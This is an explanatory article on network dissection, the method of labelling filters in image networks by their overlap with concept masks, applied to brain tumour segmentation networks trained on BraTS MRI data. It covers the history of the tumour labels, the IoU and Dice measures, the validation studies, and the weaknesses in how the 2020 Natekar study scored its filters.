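# Network dissection in medical segmentation networks: how filters are matched to concepts, and when the labels mislead

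## Segmentation networks, filters and brain tumour labels

Network dissection gives human-readable names to single filters, the small pattern-matching units inside an image-processing neural network. It finds where in a set of images a filter responds most strongly and measures how much those places overlap regions that people have marked and named. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied the method to networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They reported some filters that matched the tumour regions in the training labels and others that seemed to match things the networks had no labels for, such as white and grey matter. How reliable those names are depends on what such a network computes, what the scans show, and what the tumour labels stand for, which has changed over the years.

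### From scan to mask

A segmentation network labels each pixel in an image as inside or outside a given region, producing a yes-or-no map called a mask. It first computes a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and region, and a cut-off turns that number into yes or no. Many medical scans are three-dimensional and are made of voxels, small cubes of tissue, instead of pixels. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that came second in the 2025 round of the field's main competition. The network has four output maps, one per region, and applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each separately, so a voxel can belong to several regions.

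A segmentation network passes a scan through layers of filters to produce a mask. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network places the grid over each location in its input in turn, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The totals, one per location, form the filter's activation map. If the left column of the grid holds positive weights, the middle column zeros and the right column negative weights of matching size, the activation map will have high values where the input changes from bright to dark from left to right, and values near zero over even tissue. A person could identify this filter as an edge detector by reading its weights.

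Most filters are harder to interpret. Schaffer, Brawanski and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Segmentation with Special Emphasis on the Non-Enhancing Brain Tumor Compartment*, built a 3D network whose first layer has 32 filters, each three voxels on a side. Each filter takes four scans of the same head as input, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 weights, and it produces one activation map. Filters in later layers take the previous layer's activation maps as input instead of the scans, so they respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier filters detected. Papers on the subject also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron.

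During training, an algorithm sets these weights by comparing the network's output masks with masks that experts have approved and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the difference. Because the algorithm compares masks only at the output, training doesn't specify what a filter in the middle of the network should respond to. Researchers have to work out the filter's role afterwards, and it may not have a single one.

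The usual layout for medical segmentation is the U-Net, and Schaffer and colleagues give a plain account of it. The first half, the encoder, alternates layers of filters with steps that shrink the activation maps, typically halving each side. As the maps get smaller, the number of filters grows and each value in a map draws on a larger patch of the scan. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the maps step by step until the output is as fine as the scan. Shrinking throws away exact positions, which matter a good deal when the task is to draw an outline. Skip connections make up for this by carrying the encoder's maps straight across to the decoder stage of the same size, where the network stacks them with the decoder's own. (In the version that Schaffer and colleagues built, it adds them together instead.)

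The shrinking also limits how precisely a filter can mark anything. The network of Schaffer and colleagues takes in a block of 80 × 160 × 128 voxels and works at four sizes. After three halvings, the smallest maps are 10 × 20 × 16, and each activation value stands for a cube eight voxels on a side. Comparing such a map with an expert's mask requires enlarging it first, which adds no detail.

Natekar and colleagues trained three networks of this family on 2D slices, because 3D activation maps are harder to display and interpret. Two are U-Nets with different encoders, the DenseUnet and the ResUnet. The third, the SimUnet, resembles the ResUnet but lacks both the skip connections and the shorter "residual" links that bypass individual layers. It scored worst of the three, but because it lacks both kinds of link, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

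### Four kinds of MRI scan

All three networks learned to segment gliomas, tumours that resemble the brain's supporting (glial) cells and make up about 80% of malignant primary tumours of the central nervous system. The scans came from BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, which has run since 2012 and publishes scans with expert-approved masks. Each case has four MRI sequences, which are scans of the same head taken with different settings. The organisers align these scans with one another, resample them to voxels of one cubic millimetre and remove the skull.

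On a T1-weighted scan (T1), white matter is brighter than grey matter, and fluid is dark. The second sequence, T1Gd, is a T1 scan taken after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent. Gadolinium leaks out of the blood where a tumour has damaged the barrier between blood vessels and brain, and that tissue turns bright, or "enhances". Radiologists also need the plain T1 scan because some areas, such as old bleeding, are bright before any injection.

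T2-weighted (T2) scans show water as bright, including the fluid in the brain's ventricles and in swollen tissue. The fourth sequence, FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery), is a T2 scan with the signal from free fluid suppressed, so the ventricles look dark and swollen or otherwise abnormal tissue stands out. Bakas, Reyes and colleagues (2018) report in *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* that T1Gd and FLAIR were the most useful of the four sequences for drawing the masks.

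### The labelled regions and how they nest

In the 2018 data, which Natekar and colleagues used, the annotators marked regions mainly by how they looked on these scans. Enhancing tumour is brighter on T1Gd than on T1. The necrotic core, dead tissue that often sits inside an enhancing rim, is dark on T1Gd. Edema, the swelling around the tumour, is bright on FLAIR.

The challenge scores networks on combinations of these regions. Tumour core is the enhancing tumour plus the necrotic core, roughly what a surgeon would remove. Whole tumour is the tumour core plus the edema. Enhancing tumour is therefore part of the tumour core, which is part of the whole tumour. Many networks train directly on these nested regions. The one that Qu and colleagues describe has no output for edema, and its final label map gives that label to the whole-tumour voxels that are not in the other regions.

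"Edema" is also no longer the official name. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) still used the abbreviation ED, for "edematous/invaded tissue". By 2023 the challenge's documents had changed to "surrounding non-enhancing FLAIR hyperintensity" (SNFH), meaning the area around the tumour core that is bright on FLAIR and does not take up contrast. The necrotic core became the "non-enhancing tumor core" (NETC). *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (2023), which covers tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, uses both new names and records that enhancing tumour moved from label 4 to label 3 that year. The 2025 BraTS design document keeps the new names.

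| BraTS round | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Necrosis | Edema | Non-enhancing tumour | Enhancing tumour |
| 2017–2018 | Necrosis and non-enhancing tumour | Edema | Unused | Enhancing tumour |
| 2021 | Necrosis | Edema and non-enhancing tumour | Unused | Enhancing tumour |
| 2023 | NETC | SNFH | Enhancing tumour | Unused |
| 2025 | NETC | SNFH | Enhancing tissue | Resection cavity |

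The resection cavity is the hole that surgery leaves. The challenge added it as a label in 2024, along with scans of treated patients. It is not included in either the tumour core or the whole tumour.

Non-enhancing tumour, solid tumour that does not take up contrast, has been regrouped more than any other region in the table. Schaffer and colleagues found no stated reason for its merger with necrosis, but Bakas and colleagues explain that some annotators overestimated the region, the scans often showed little evidence for it, and requiring everyone to draw it risked ranking networks by whose annotator they happened to agree with. By 2021 it was grouped with edema instead. "Tumour core" in 2018 therefore included solid tissue that "tumour core" in 2021 left out, and a filter's overlap with the region could change between the two datasets even if the filter did not.

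The new name for label 2 describes the masks' contents more accurately. In *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge*, Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues (2024) told annotators working on treated patients' scans to include edema, non-enhancing tumour, scarring and the after-effects of radiation in this label, since these look too much alike to separate on the available scans. The older masks were not pure edema either. Bakas and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the BraTS regions are "image-based" and do not reflect strict biological entities. Most papers about the insides of these networks still call label 2 edema, including *Med-SegLens* by Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026).

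But SNFH doesn't cover everything that is bright on FLAIR, so two areas can look much the same while only one lies inside the mask. Older people often have bright patches in the white matter from disease of the small blood vessels, and the BraTS instructions exclude patches that clearly have this cause. Correia de Verdier and colleagues list including them as a typical error of automatic segmentation. *GLI-AL*, a set of extra labels for 1,251 BraTS cases, was made partly because the original masks group these patches with normal tissue.

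### Measuring overlap: IoU and Dice

Intersection over union (IoU) and Dice measure the overlap between two sets of pixels, whether they come from a filter and a region or from a network's output and an expert's mask. IoU is the number of pixels the two sets share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

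In an invented example, a slice has 60 pixels of enhancing tumour, 40 of necrotic core and 150 of edema, so the tumour core has 100 pixels and the whole tumour has 250. A filter's strongest activations cover all 60 pixels of enhancing tumour and 20 of the edema, 80 in total.

| Region | Pixels in region | Shared with the filter | Pixels in either | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
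| Tumour core | 100 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Whole tumour | 250 | 80 | 250 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Because the three regions are nested, the same activations can overlap all of them. A fairly high IoU with tumour core doesn't by itself show that tumour core is the best label for the filter.

Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, and each determines the other. Write *I* for the shared pixels and *S* for the two sizes added together. Dice is then 2*I*/*S*. Adding the sizes counts the shared pixels twice, so the number of pixels in either mask is *S* − *I*, and IoU is *I*/(*S* − *I*). Dividing top and bottom by *S* and putting Dice/2 in place of *I*/*S* gives

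IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

The conversion matters here because Natekar and colleagues score their filters by IoU but their networks by Dice. Their best network, the DenseUnet, reached a Dice of 0.83 for whole tumour on 48 held-out scans, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.83/1.17, or 0.71. A filter with an IoU of 0.7 for whole tumour would therefore be about as good at outlining the tumour as the entire network, although 0.7 looks well short of 0.83. For enhancing tumour the SimUnet's Dice of 0.523 becomes an IoU of only 0.35. (The formula is exact for one pair of masks. Applied to an average of Dice scores over many scans, it gives a figure at or slightly below the true average IoU.)

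These were not leading networks even in 2020, and Natekar and colleagues say they did not aim for top performance. Qu and colleagues report 0.87 for whole tumour on the 2025 test set, but that is a "lesion-wise" Dice, which scores each patch of tumour separately, so missing small patches lowers the score even when large ones are segmented well. The two numbers are not directly comparable.

### Why anyone would name a filter

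A good Dice score shows that a network's outlines agree with the experts' on the test scans, but not how it produces them. The network can be relying on a cue that works on those scans and fails at another hospital. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, count finding such cases among the main uses of looking inside these models. Knowing what each part of a network responds to would also help with repairs. If a network misses edema in children, for example, an engineer could check whether the parts that usually respond to edema have stopped responding. Ahmed and colleagues pursue this goal with features they extract from combinations of filters. Natekar and colleagues hope, more broadly, that signs of human-like organisation inside a network will help doctors and regulators accept it.

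A wrong name would undermine each of these uses. Suppose a filter is labelled "edema" but responds to anything bright on FLAIR. On most tumour scans the two descriptions pick out nearly the same pixels, so the name looks correct. But in an older patient with small-vessel disease, the filter responds just as strongly to white matter that has nothing to do with the tumour. An engineer who trusts the name may look for the fault in the wrong part of the network. A hospital that accepted the network partly because it seemed to contain an edema detector would have been wrongly reassured.

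## How network dissection scores a filter

The method that Natekar and colleagues applied to brain scans comes from research on photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for classification networks, which give each image a single label, such as "kitchen" or "coast", and are trained without masks. The method treats each filter as a small segmentation network and names it after the concept it segments best, such as cat, wood or sky. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the same method at greater length and adds several tests.

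### The Broden images

Network dissection can match a filter only to concepts that are labelled in the probe images. To cover as many concepts as possible, Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled photographs into one probe dataset, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which contains six kinds of concepts.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
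|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, named by a program |

The rows add up to 1,376 concepts, but Zhou and colleagues count 1,197, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind. When merging the collections, the researchers reduced each label to a plain English word, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", so the same activations can overlap all three concepts, just as they can overlap all three nested tumour regions on a brain scan.

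The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to the corner of a room, which will score badly on every concept because Broden has no label for corners. A filter for the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, since the label "chair" covers far more than that. A filter with a low score may therefore still respond to something specific.

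### From activations to a score

Scoring starts by running every Broden image through the network and storing each filter's activation map for each image. This requires no further training.

The program then sets a threshold *T* for each filter. It pools the filter's activation values from all locations in all images and chooses *T* so that only 0.5% of them exceed it, or P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005, where *a* is an activation of that filter. In a layer whose maps are 14 × 14, each image contributes 196 values, so on average about one location per image exceeds the threshold. These locations may be spread unevenly across images. For example, a filter that responds to aeroplanes may exceed its threshold at dozens of places in a picture of an airport and nowhere in a hundred pictures of kitchens.

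Each filter needs its own threshold because activations have no common scale. One filter's values may run into the hundreds while another's stay below one. Since each threshold keeps the top 0.5% of that filter's activations, practically every filter ends up with an activation mask, including filters that have learned nothing useful.

Zhou and colleagues kept the share this small because they found that looser thresholds give more filters general labels, such as colours. For example, a filter that responds most strongly to horses and another that responds most strongly to paintings are then both labelled "brown".

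Next, the program enlarges the activation map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation. Each new value is an average of the four nearest old values, weighted towards the closer ones. For example, a point halfway between an 8 and a 4 gets a 6. The program places each old value at the centre of the image patch the filter used to compute it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a filter may respond to something off-centre in its patch, which shifts the enlarged map by a few pixels. All pixels at or above *T* then form the activation mask. Because *T* is calculated from the maps before they are enlarged, the share of active pixels is only roughly 0.5%.

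The last step compares masks. For filter *k* and concept *c*, the score is

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

where *M*(*x*) is the filter's activation mask on image *x* and *L*(*x*) is the concept mask on the same image. The symbols ∩ and ∪ stand for the shared pixels and the pixels in either mask, and both sums run over the images.

The program adds up the pixels from all images before it divides, so large regions weigh more than small ones. Suppose a filter and a concept overlap on 900 of the 1,000 pixels they together cover in one image, and on none of the 9,000 they together cover in another. The average of the two images' IoUs would be 0.45, but the dataset-wide IoU is 900/10,000, or 0.09. Images without the concept also count. If a supposed airplane filter also responds strongly to kitchen taps, those pixels enlarge the denominator and lower its score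 for "airplane".

The one exception is that the sums for each concept include only images with at least one label of the same kind, because the five collections don't all have every kind of label. A filter's score for "chequered", for example, depends only on the images with texture labels.

### What a score of 0.04 means

An invented example shows how the numbers behave. A probe dataset has 10 million pixels. A filter's activation masks cover 0.5% of them, or 50,000. The concept covers 200,000, and the two share 30,000. The number of pixels in at least one mask is 50,000 + 200,000 − 30,000 = 220,000, so

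IoU = 30,000 / 220,000 = 0.136.

That score looks poor next to the IoU of 0.71 that corresponds to the best whole-tumour Dice of Natekar and colleagues, but it combines two very different proportions. The concept contains 60% of the filter's active pixels, but those pixels cover only 15% of the concept. Because the filter has 50,000 active pixels and the concept has 200,000, the filter could cover at most a quarter of the concept, and the highest possible IoU is 0.25. A later section discusses how far a score depends on the size of the concept.

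Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. In the example, the IoU equals 0.04 when the number of shared pixels *I* satisfies *I*/(250,000 − *I*) = 0.04, so *I* = 10,000/1.04, or about 9,600. The filter can therefore pass with 19% of its active pixels inside the concept, while covering less than 5% of the concept.

A filter that just passes the cut-off still overlaps the concept nearly ten times as much as chance would predict. If its 50,000 active pixels were scattered at random, about 2% of them, or 1,000, would fall inside the concept, for an IoU of 0.004. So the label "cat detector" can be evidence of a real association with cats and still be a bad description of most of what activates the filter.

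Bau and colleagues chose the cut-off to compare whole networks. They report that other values change the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. The exact value matters much more when someone uses the same cut-off to decide whether to label a particular filter with a concept.

A filter can pass the cut-off for several concepts, and the method then keeps only the one with the highest IoU. This simplifies counting but hides filters that respond to more than one concept. Bau and colleagues show one filter in the GoogLeNet network that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, so a single label describes at most part of what either filter does.

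Zhou and colleagues sum up a layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts among its filters' top labels. Ten filters labelled "airplane" add one to the count. They acknowledge that this measure favours wide layers. When they tripled the filters in a network's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, the count rose considerably while accuracy stayed about the same. Increasing the number of filters to 1,024 and 2,048 added few new concepts.

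Each score is also an estimate, because other images would give a somewhat different number. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives a limit on the error for independent samples. In the simplest case, each image is one sample that either shows the concept or doesn't, and either activates the filter or doesn't. If *n* images show the concept, activate the filter, or both, the measured IoU lies within √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) of the true value with 95% probability. For *n* = 100, that is 0.14, more than three times the 0.04 cut-off. The limit grows to 0.23 if it has to hold for all 1,197 concepts at once, as it should when the program picks the best of them.

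These are worst-case figures, and the real error is usually smaller. They also don't apply directly to pixel counts, because neighbouring pixels in one photograph are far from independent. But they are a reason to give little weight to a narrow pass based on few images, even if those images contain millions of pixels.

Yan and colleagues also tested how stable the labels are by drawing 100 new probe datasets at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and relabelling filters of an image classifier on each. In their examples, network dissection gave steadier labels than CLIP-Dissect, a later method that uses an image-and-text model instead of masks. They suggest that network dissection is steadier because it uses information about where a concept appears.

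### Comparing the labels with people's judgement

The concept with the highest IoU for a filter can be one that people wouldn't recognise in the filter's activations. Bau and colleagues checked for this with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on 205 kinds of scene.

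The baseline came from an earlier study in which three people independently described each filter after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues took the most common description or, where the three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters then judged whether each description was valid, and the comparison included only filters whose descriptions passed.

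For each of these filters, raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged, yes or no, whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and some from network dissection. The researchers mixed them at random and didn't tell the raters which was which.

| Layer | Filters with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
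|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come fairly close to the human ones at conv5 but not at conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures match only a minority of what those filters respond to. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object filters but only 39% for texture filters, although they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture filters.

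The percentages exclude filters without a valid human description, which were 62 of the 256 at conv5. Network dissection may well have labelled some of those filters, but the study doesn't test whether those labels were good. The raters were judging everyday things in photographs, whereas a similar check of filters in a tumour network would need people who can read MRI scans.

The program labelled one conv4 filter "crosswalk", while people labelled it "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", while people chose "windows". The "crosswalk" label is probably too narrow, like labelling a filter "edema" when it responds to anything bright on FLAIR.

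Raters who see only a filter's strongest activations can't tell whether the concept also appears in many places where the filter stays inactive, and adding more raters wouldn't fix this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a filter that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The filter activates only on the dogs and the cat, so a rater who sees just those pictures will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are also animals and don't activate the filter.

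Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 ways of scoring labels. In the first, they randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels. In the second, they added false labels until the concept doubled in size. A sound score should fall in both tests. The share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept, which is what the raters measured, never fell in the second test. IoU fell in 94% of cases in the first test and more than 99% in the second, and was one of five measures to pass both.

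IoU therefore catches labels that are too general better than the study that validated it. But another of the five scores, the correlation between activation and concept, did better on filters whose correct label the researchers knew in advance. It ranked the right labels higher, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because IoU's threshold reduces every activation to active or inactive and discards the rest of the information.

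### Mixing the filters at random

It isn't obvious that single filters are the right things to name. At each location, the conv5 layer of AlexNet produces 256 values, one per filter, and the next layer uses them all together. Before network dissection, the usual view was that a random mixture of filters is as easy to interpret as a single filter. If that were true, we would learn little from a filter's label about how the network organises its information, because any random mixture would yield an equally good label.

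Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the filters with mixtures. For example, two filters with activations *a* and *b* could become 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and 0.6*b* − 0.8*a*. The new pair contains the same information, since 0.6 times the first value minus 0.8 times the second gives back *a*, and *b* can be recovered in a similar way. But if *a* was high on horses and *b* was high on sky, the first mixture is high on both and matches neither mask well.

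The researchers also mixed all 256 filters at once, using random weights. This kind of mixture is called a rotation because it preserves lengths and angles if the 256 values are treated as coordinates. The next layer reverses the rotation before proceeding as usual, so the network's output for every image is identical and its accuracy cannot change. The number of unique detectors still fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the loss grew gradually with the size of the rotation.

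Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a clear drop in both. To test whether a network can learn from a rotated layer when nothing reverses the rotation, they kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper ones, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the upper layers evidently depend little on concepts being in single filters.

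Concepts line up with single filters much more often than with random mixtures. This is good evidence against the older view, and it means that naming filters is not arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues also found a possible source of the older view. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activate a random mixture look highly consistent, so someone who judged by those images alone could easily have missed the weaker match that the IoU over the whole dataset reveals.

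A likely reason that concepts align with individual filters is that most networks replace negative totals with zero for each filter separately. A rotation before that step would change the result, so the step treats individual filters differently from arbitrary mixtures of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this a "privileged basis" and says it encourages features to line up with single filters but does not guarantee it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers another hypothesis, that the most interpretable filters are those that are active while the others are not.

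The rotation test compares single filters only with random mixtures of filters, so well-chosen mixtures could still be better things to name. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, searched for rotations that separate the different things a classifier relies on. For the answer "basketball", their method split one layer's contribution into four parts that corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Their rotations leave the output unchanged too. They didn't count unique detectors, so the two results can't be compared directly, but theirs shows that useful concepts can lie in groups of filters. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also cites evidence that one concept often involves several filters and that one filter often takes part in several concepts.

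The test also measures a whole layer, not individual filters. Many of the original detectors could still have wrong labels even when the count drops by 80%, and the remaining 20% shows that random mixtures of filters get some labels too. Because the result is based only on overlap, it can't establish that the network uses a labelled filter. That requires ablation experiments like those in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018).

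### Batch normalisation

How well filters match concepts also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's activations during training to keep their average and spread within a steady range. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of unique detectors dropped markedly. By comparison, three training runs from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

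They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer, which would have much the same effect as the random rotation. They call this an intuition and did not test it. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent detectors from forming, though. ResNet-152, which uses it as standard, had the most unique detectors of all the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, but its last layer is also much wider than AlexNet's.

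Many U-Nets use batch normalisation or a similar method, so this matters for tumour networks too. Two networks can segment equally well but differ a good deal in how many of their filters match a concept, so that count is a poor guide to how well a network segments.

### Masks from another network

Marking pixels by hand is slow, and hand-marked images are not always the kind a network was built for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore used a segmentation network to produce the concept masks. This let them probe a scene classifier with held-out images from its own dataset instead of Broden. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, partly because they split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part. They loosened the activation threshold from 0.5% to 1% and kept the 0.04 cut-off.

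The scores now measure agreement with another network's masks, which contain errors. Against human masks, that segmentation network reached a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. A filter that marked every aeroplane perfectly would still get a lower score if the reference masks were wrong.

One of the 2020 paper's main examples is a filter labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. To check that label in a second way, the researchers took photographs from a different dataset and classified each one as an aeroplane if the filter's highest activation passed a fixed value. This rule separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A filter with a low IoU can evidently be quite good at detecting whether a concept is present, even if it marks the concept's outline badly.

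The names given to filters can change when a network draws the masks instead of people. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled 512 filters twice on the same images, once with human masks and once with masks from a model that can segment whatever a user names. Their labels combine up to three concepts, as in "cat or dog", so they differ somewhat from those of Bau and colleagues. For the filters' highest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's, but the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines.

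## Filters that match the tumour regions a network was trained on

The first question about a match between a filter and a concept in a tumour network is whether the network was trained on labels for that concept. Explicit concepts, such as edema or tumour core, are those whose masks were training targets. The network received no labels for implicit concepts, and Natekar, on a web page about the 2020 study, gives grey matter, white matter and the tumour boundary as examples.

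Whether a concept is explicit or implicit depends on the training labels rather than the anatomy. Edema is explicit for a network trained to segment it, but would be implicit for a network trained to segment only the whole tumour.

Researchers can score a filter for an explicit concept, such as a tumour region, against expert masks. A good score isn't very surprising, because the network learned from masks of the same kind. A match with an implicit concept, such as white matter, would be more surprising, but BraTS has no white matter masks to score it against. Natekar and colleagues therefore scored only the explicit matches and identified the implicit ones by eye.

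### What the 2020 study found

Natekar and colleagues tested the three networks on 48 held-out scans, which included both low-grade and high-grade gliomas. The table gives the networks' Dice scores, with the equivalent IoU in brackets for comparison with single filters.

| Network | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseUnet | 0.830 (0.71) | 0.760 (0.61) | 0.685 (0.52) |
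| ResUnet | 0.788 (0.65) | 0.734 (0.58) | 0.649 (0.48) |
| SimUnet | 0.743 (0.59) | 0.693 (0.53) | 0.523 (0.35) |

The whole-tumour scores are fairly ordinary for 2D networks. *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors* lists 0.84 for the 2D network DeepSeg, 0.90 for its 3D version and 0.92 for the best network in the comparison, although the test scans were different.

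Natekar and colleagues present the results of network dissection by laying the filters' activation masks over brain slices. In the ResUnet, one filter's mask covers the whole tumour and another's covers the edema. A third seems to mark white and grey matter, an implicit concept. They report similar behaviour in the other two networks and conclude that individual filters may specialise in separate concepts, which they call "functional specificity".

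Their supplement shows the masks of different filters from the same layer for one input slice. The layer is convolutional layer 21 in the ResUnet and the second convolution of the first encoding block in the DenseUnet. These displays are more informative than single examples because a reader can see how filters in one layer differ on the same brain.

The study doesn't report how many filters the researchers tested or how many matched a tumour region, so it's hard to know how typical the examples are. If 1,000 filters each had a 1% chance of matching a region well on a given slice, about ten would match by luck, and a figure could show only those ten.

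There is no chance baseline either. Bau and colleagues also dissected an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Doing the same for a tumour network would be easy and would show how many matches come from training and how many from the scans and the scoring procedure.

### Changes to the scoring procedure

Natekar and colleagues followed the general method of Bau and colleagues but changed several steps. BioExp, a toolkit that two of them maintain, also differs from the procedure in their paper. Its code may not be the exact version that produced the published masks, but it shows how much the paper's description leaves unspecified.

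| Step | Bau and colleagues | Natekar and colleagues | BioExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activations above the threshold | 0.5% | 1% | Set by the user |
| Threshold | One per filter | From the filter's values over the dataset | One per filter and location |
| Clean-up of the mask | None | Remove speckle, keep the largest region inside the brain | Keep the largest region and any others over 80 pixels, then thicken |
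| Score | IoU over all images | IoU, with no sum over images | Dice on one image |
| Cut-off for a detector | 0.04 | A constant *c*, with no value given | None |

The researchers chose the 1% threshold because it gave the best-looking masks and the best Dice scores for the concepts that had expert masks. This somewhat inflates the explicit scores, because a threshold chosen for its high overlap on one set of images will usually give less overlap on new ones. The researchers don't mention using separate images to choose the threshold and to score the filters.

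Their clean-up also helps a filter look like a tumour detector. They removed isolated specks and then kept only the largest connected region inside the brain. If a filter responds to a tumour and also to a smaller patch of healthy tissue on the other side of the brain, the clean-up deletes the smaller patch before scoring, so the false alarm doesn't lower the filter's score. The score therefore measures the filter and the clean-up together, whereas the network itself receives the filter's full activation map.

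Natekar and colleagues' formula and BioExp both score a filter on one image at a time, whereas Bau and colleagues compute IoU over the whole dataset. If the image contains a tumour, the score can't show what the filter does on slices without one. Natekar and colleagues write that their whole-tumour filter detects the region "for any image in the input distribution". That may be true, but showing it would require scoring the filter over many slices, including healthy ones.

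#### Thresholds for each location

BioExp's threshold rule is the largest departure from the original method. The code runs up to 500 slices through the network and then works out a separate threshold for every location in a filter's activation map. At a setting of 1%, each location's threshold therefore depends on about five slices. (BioExp's introductory example uses a setting of 15%, or about 75 slices.)

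Suppose a filter's value is about 10 in healthy grey matter near the surface of the brain, 5 in healthy white matter, and 7 in a tumour inside the white matter. If the whole map has one threshold, any threshold low enough to include the tumour also includes the healthy grey matter. If each position has its own threshold, the tumour's 7 is compared only with values at the same position in other slices, where 5 is normal. The tumour may then count as active while most of the grey matter does not, even though the filter responds more strongly to grey matter.

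The mask therefore shows where a filter responds more than it usually does at that spot. Because tumours are in different places in different patients, the mask tends to include them and leave out anatomy that stays in the same place. This could be a reasonable way to look for unusual tissue, but Bau and colleagues were asking a different question.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because BioExp treats a value equal to the threshold as active. If a layer replaces negative totals with zero, and a filter is zero at some location in more than 99% of slices, the threshold there is also zero. The location then counts as active on every slice, including those where the filter doesn't respond. An ideal tumour filter, which is zero on all healthy tissue, would have this problem wherever tumours are rare.

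### One filter can pass for three regions

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a filter that matches one tumour region will often score fairly well for others, because the regions are nested.

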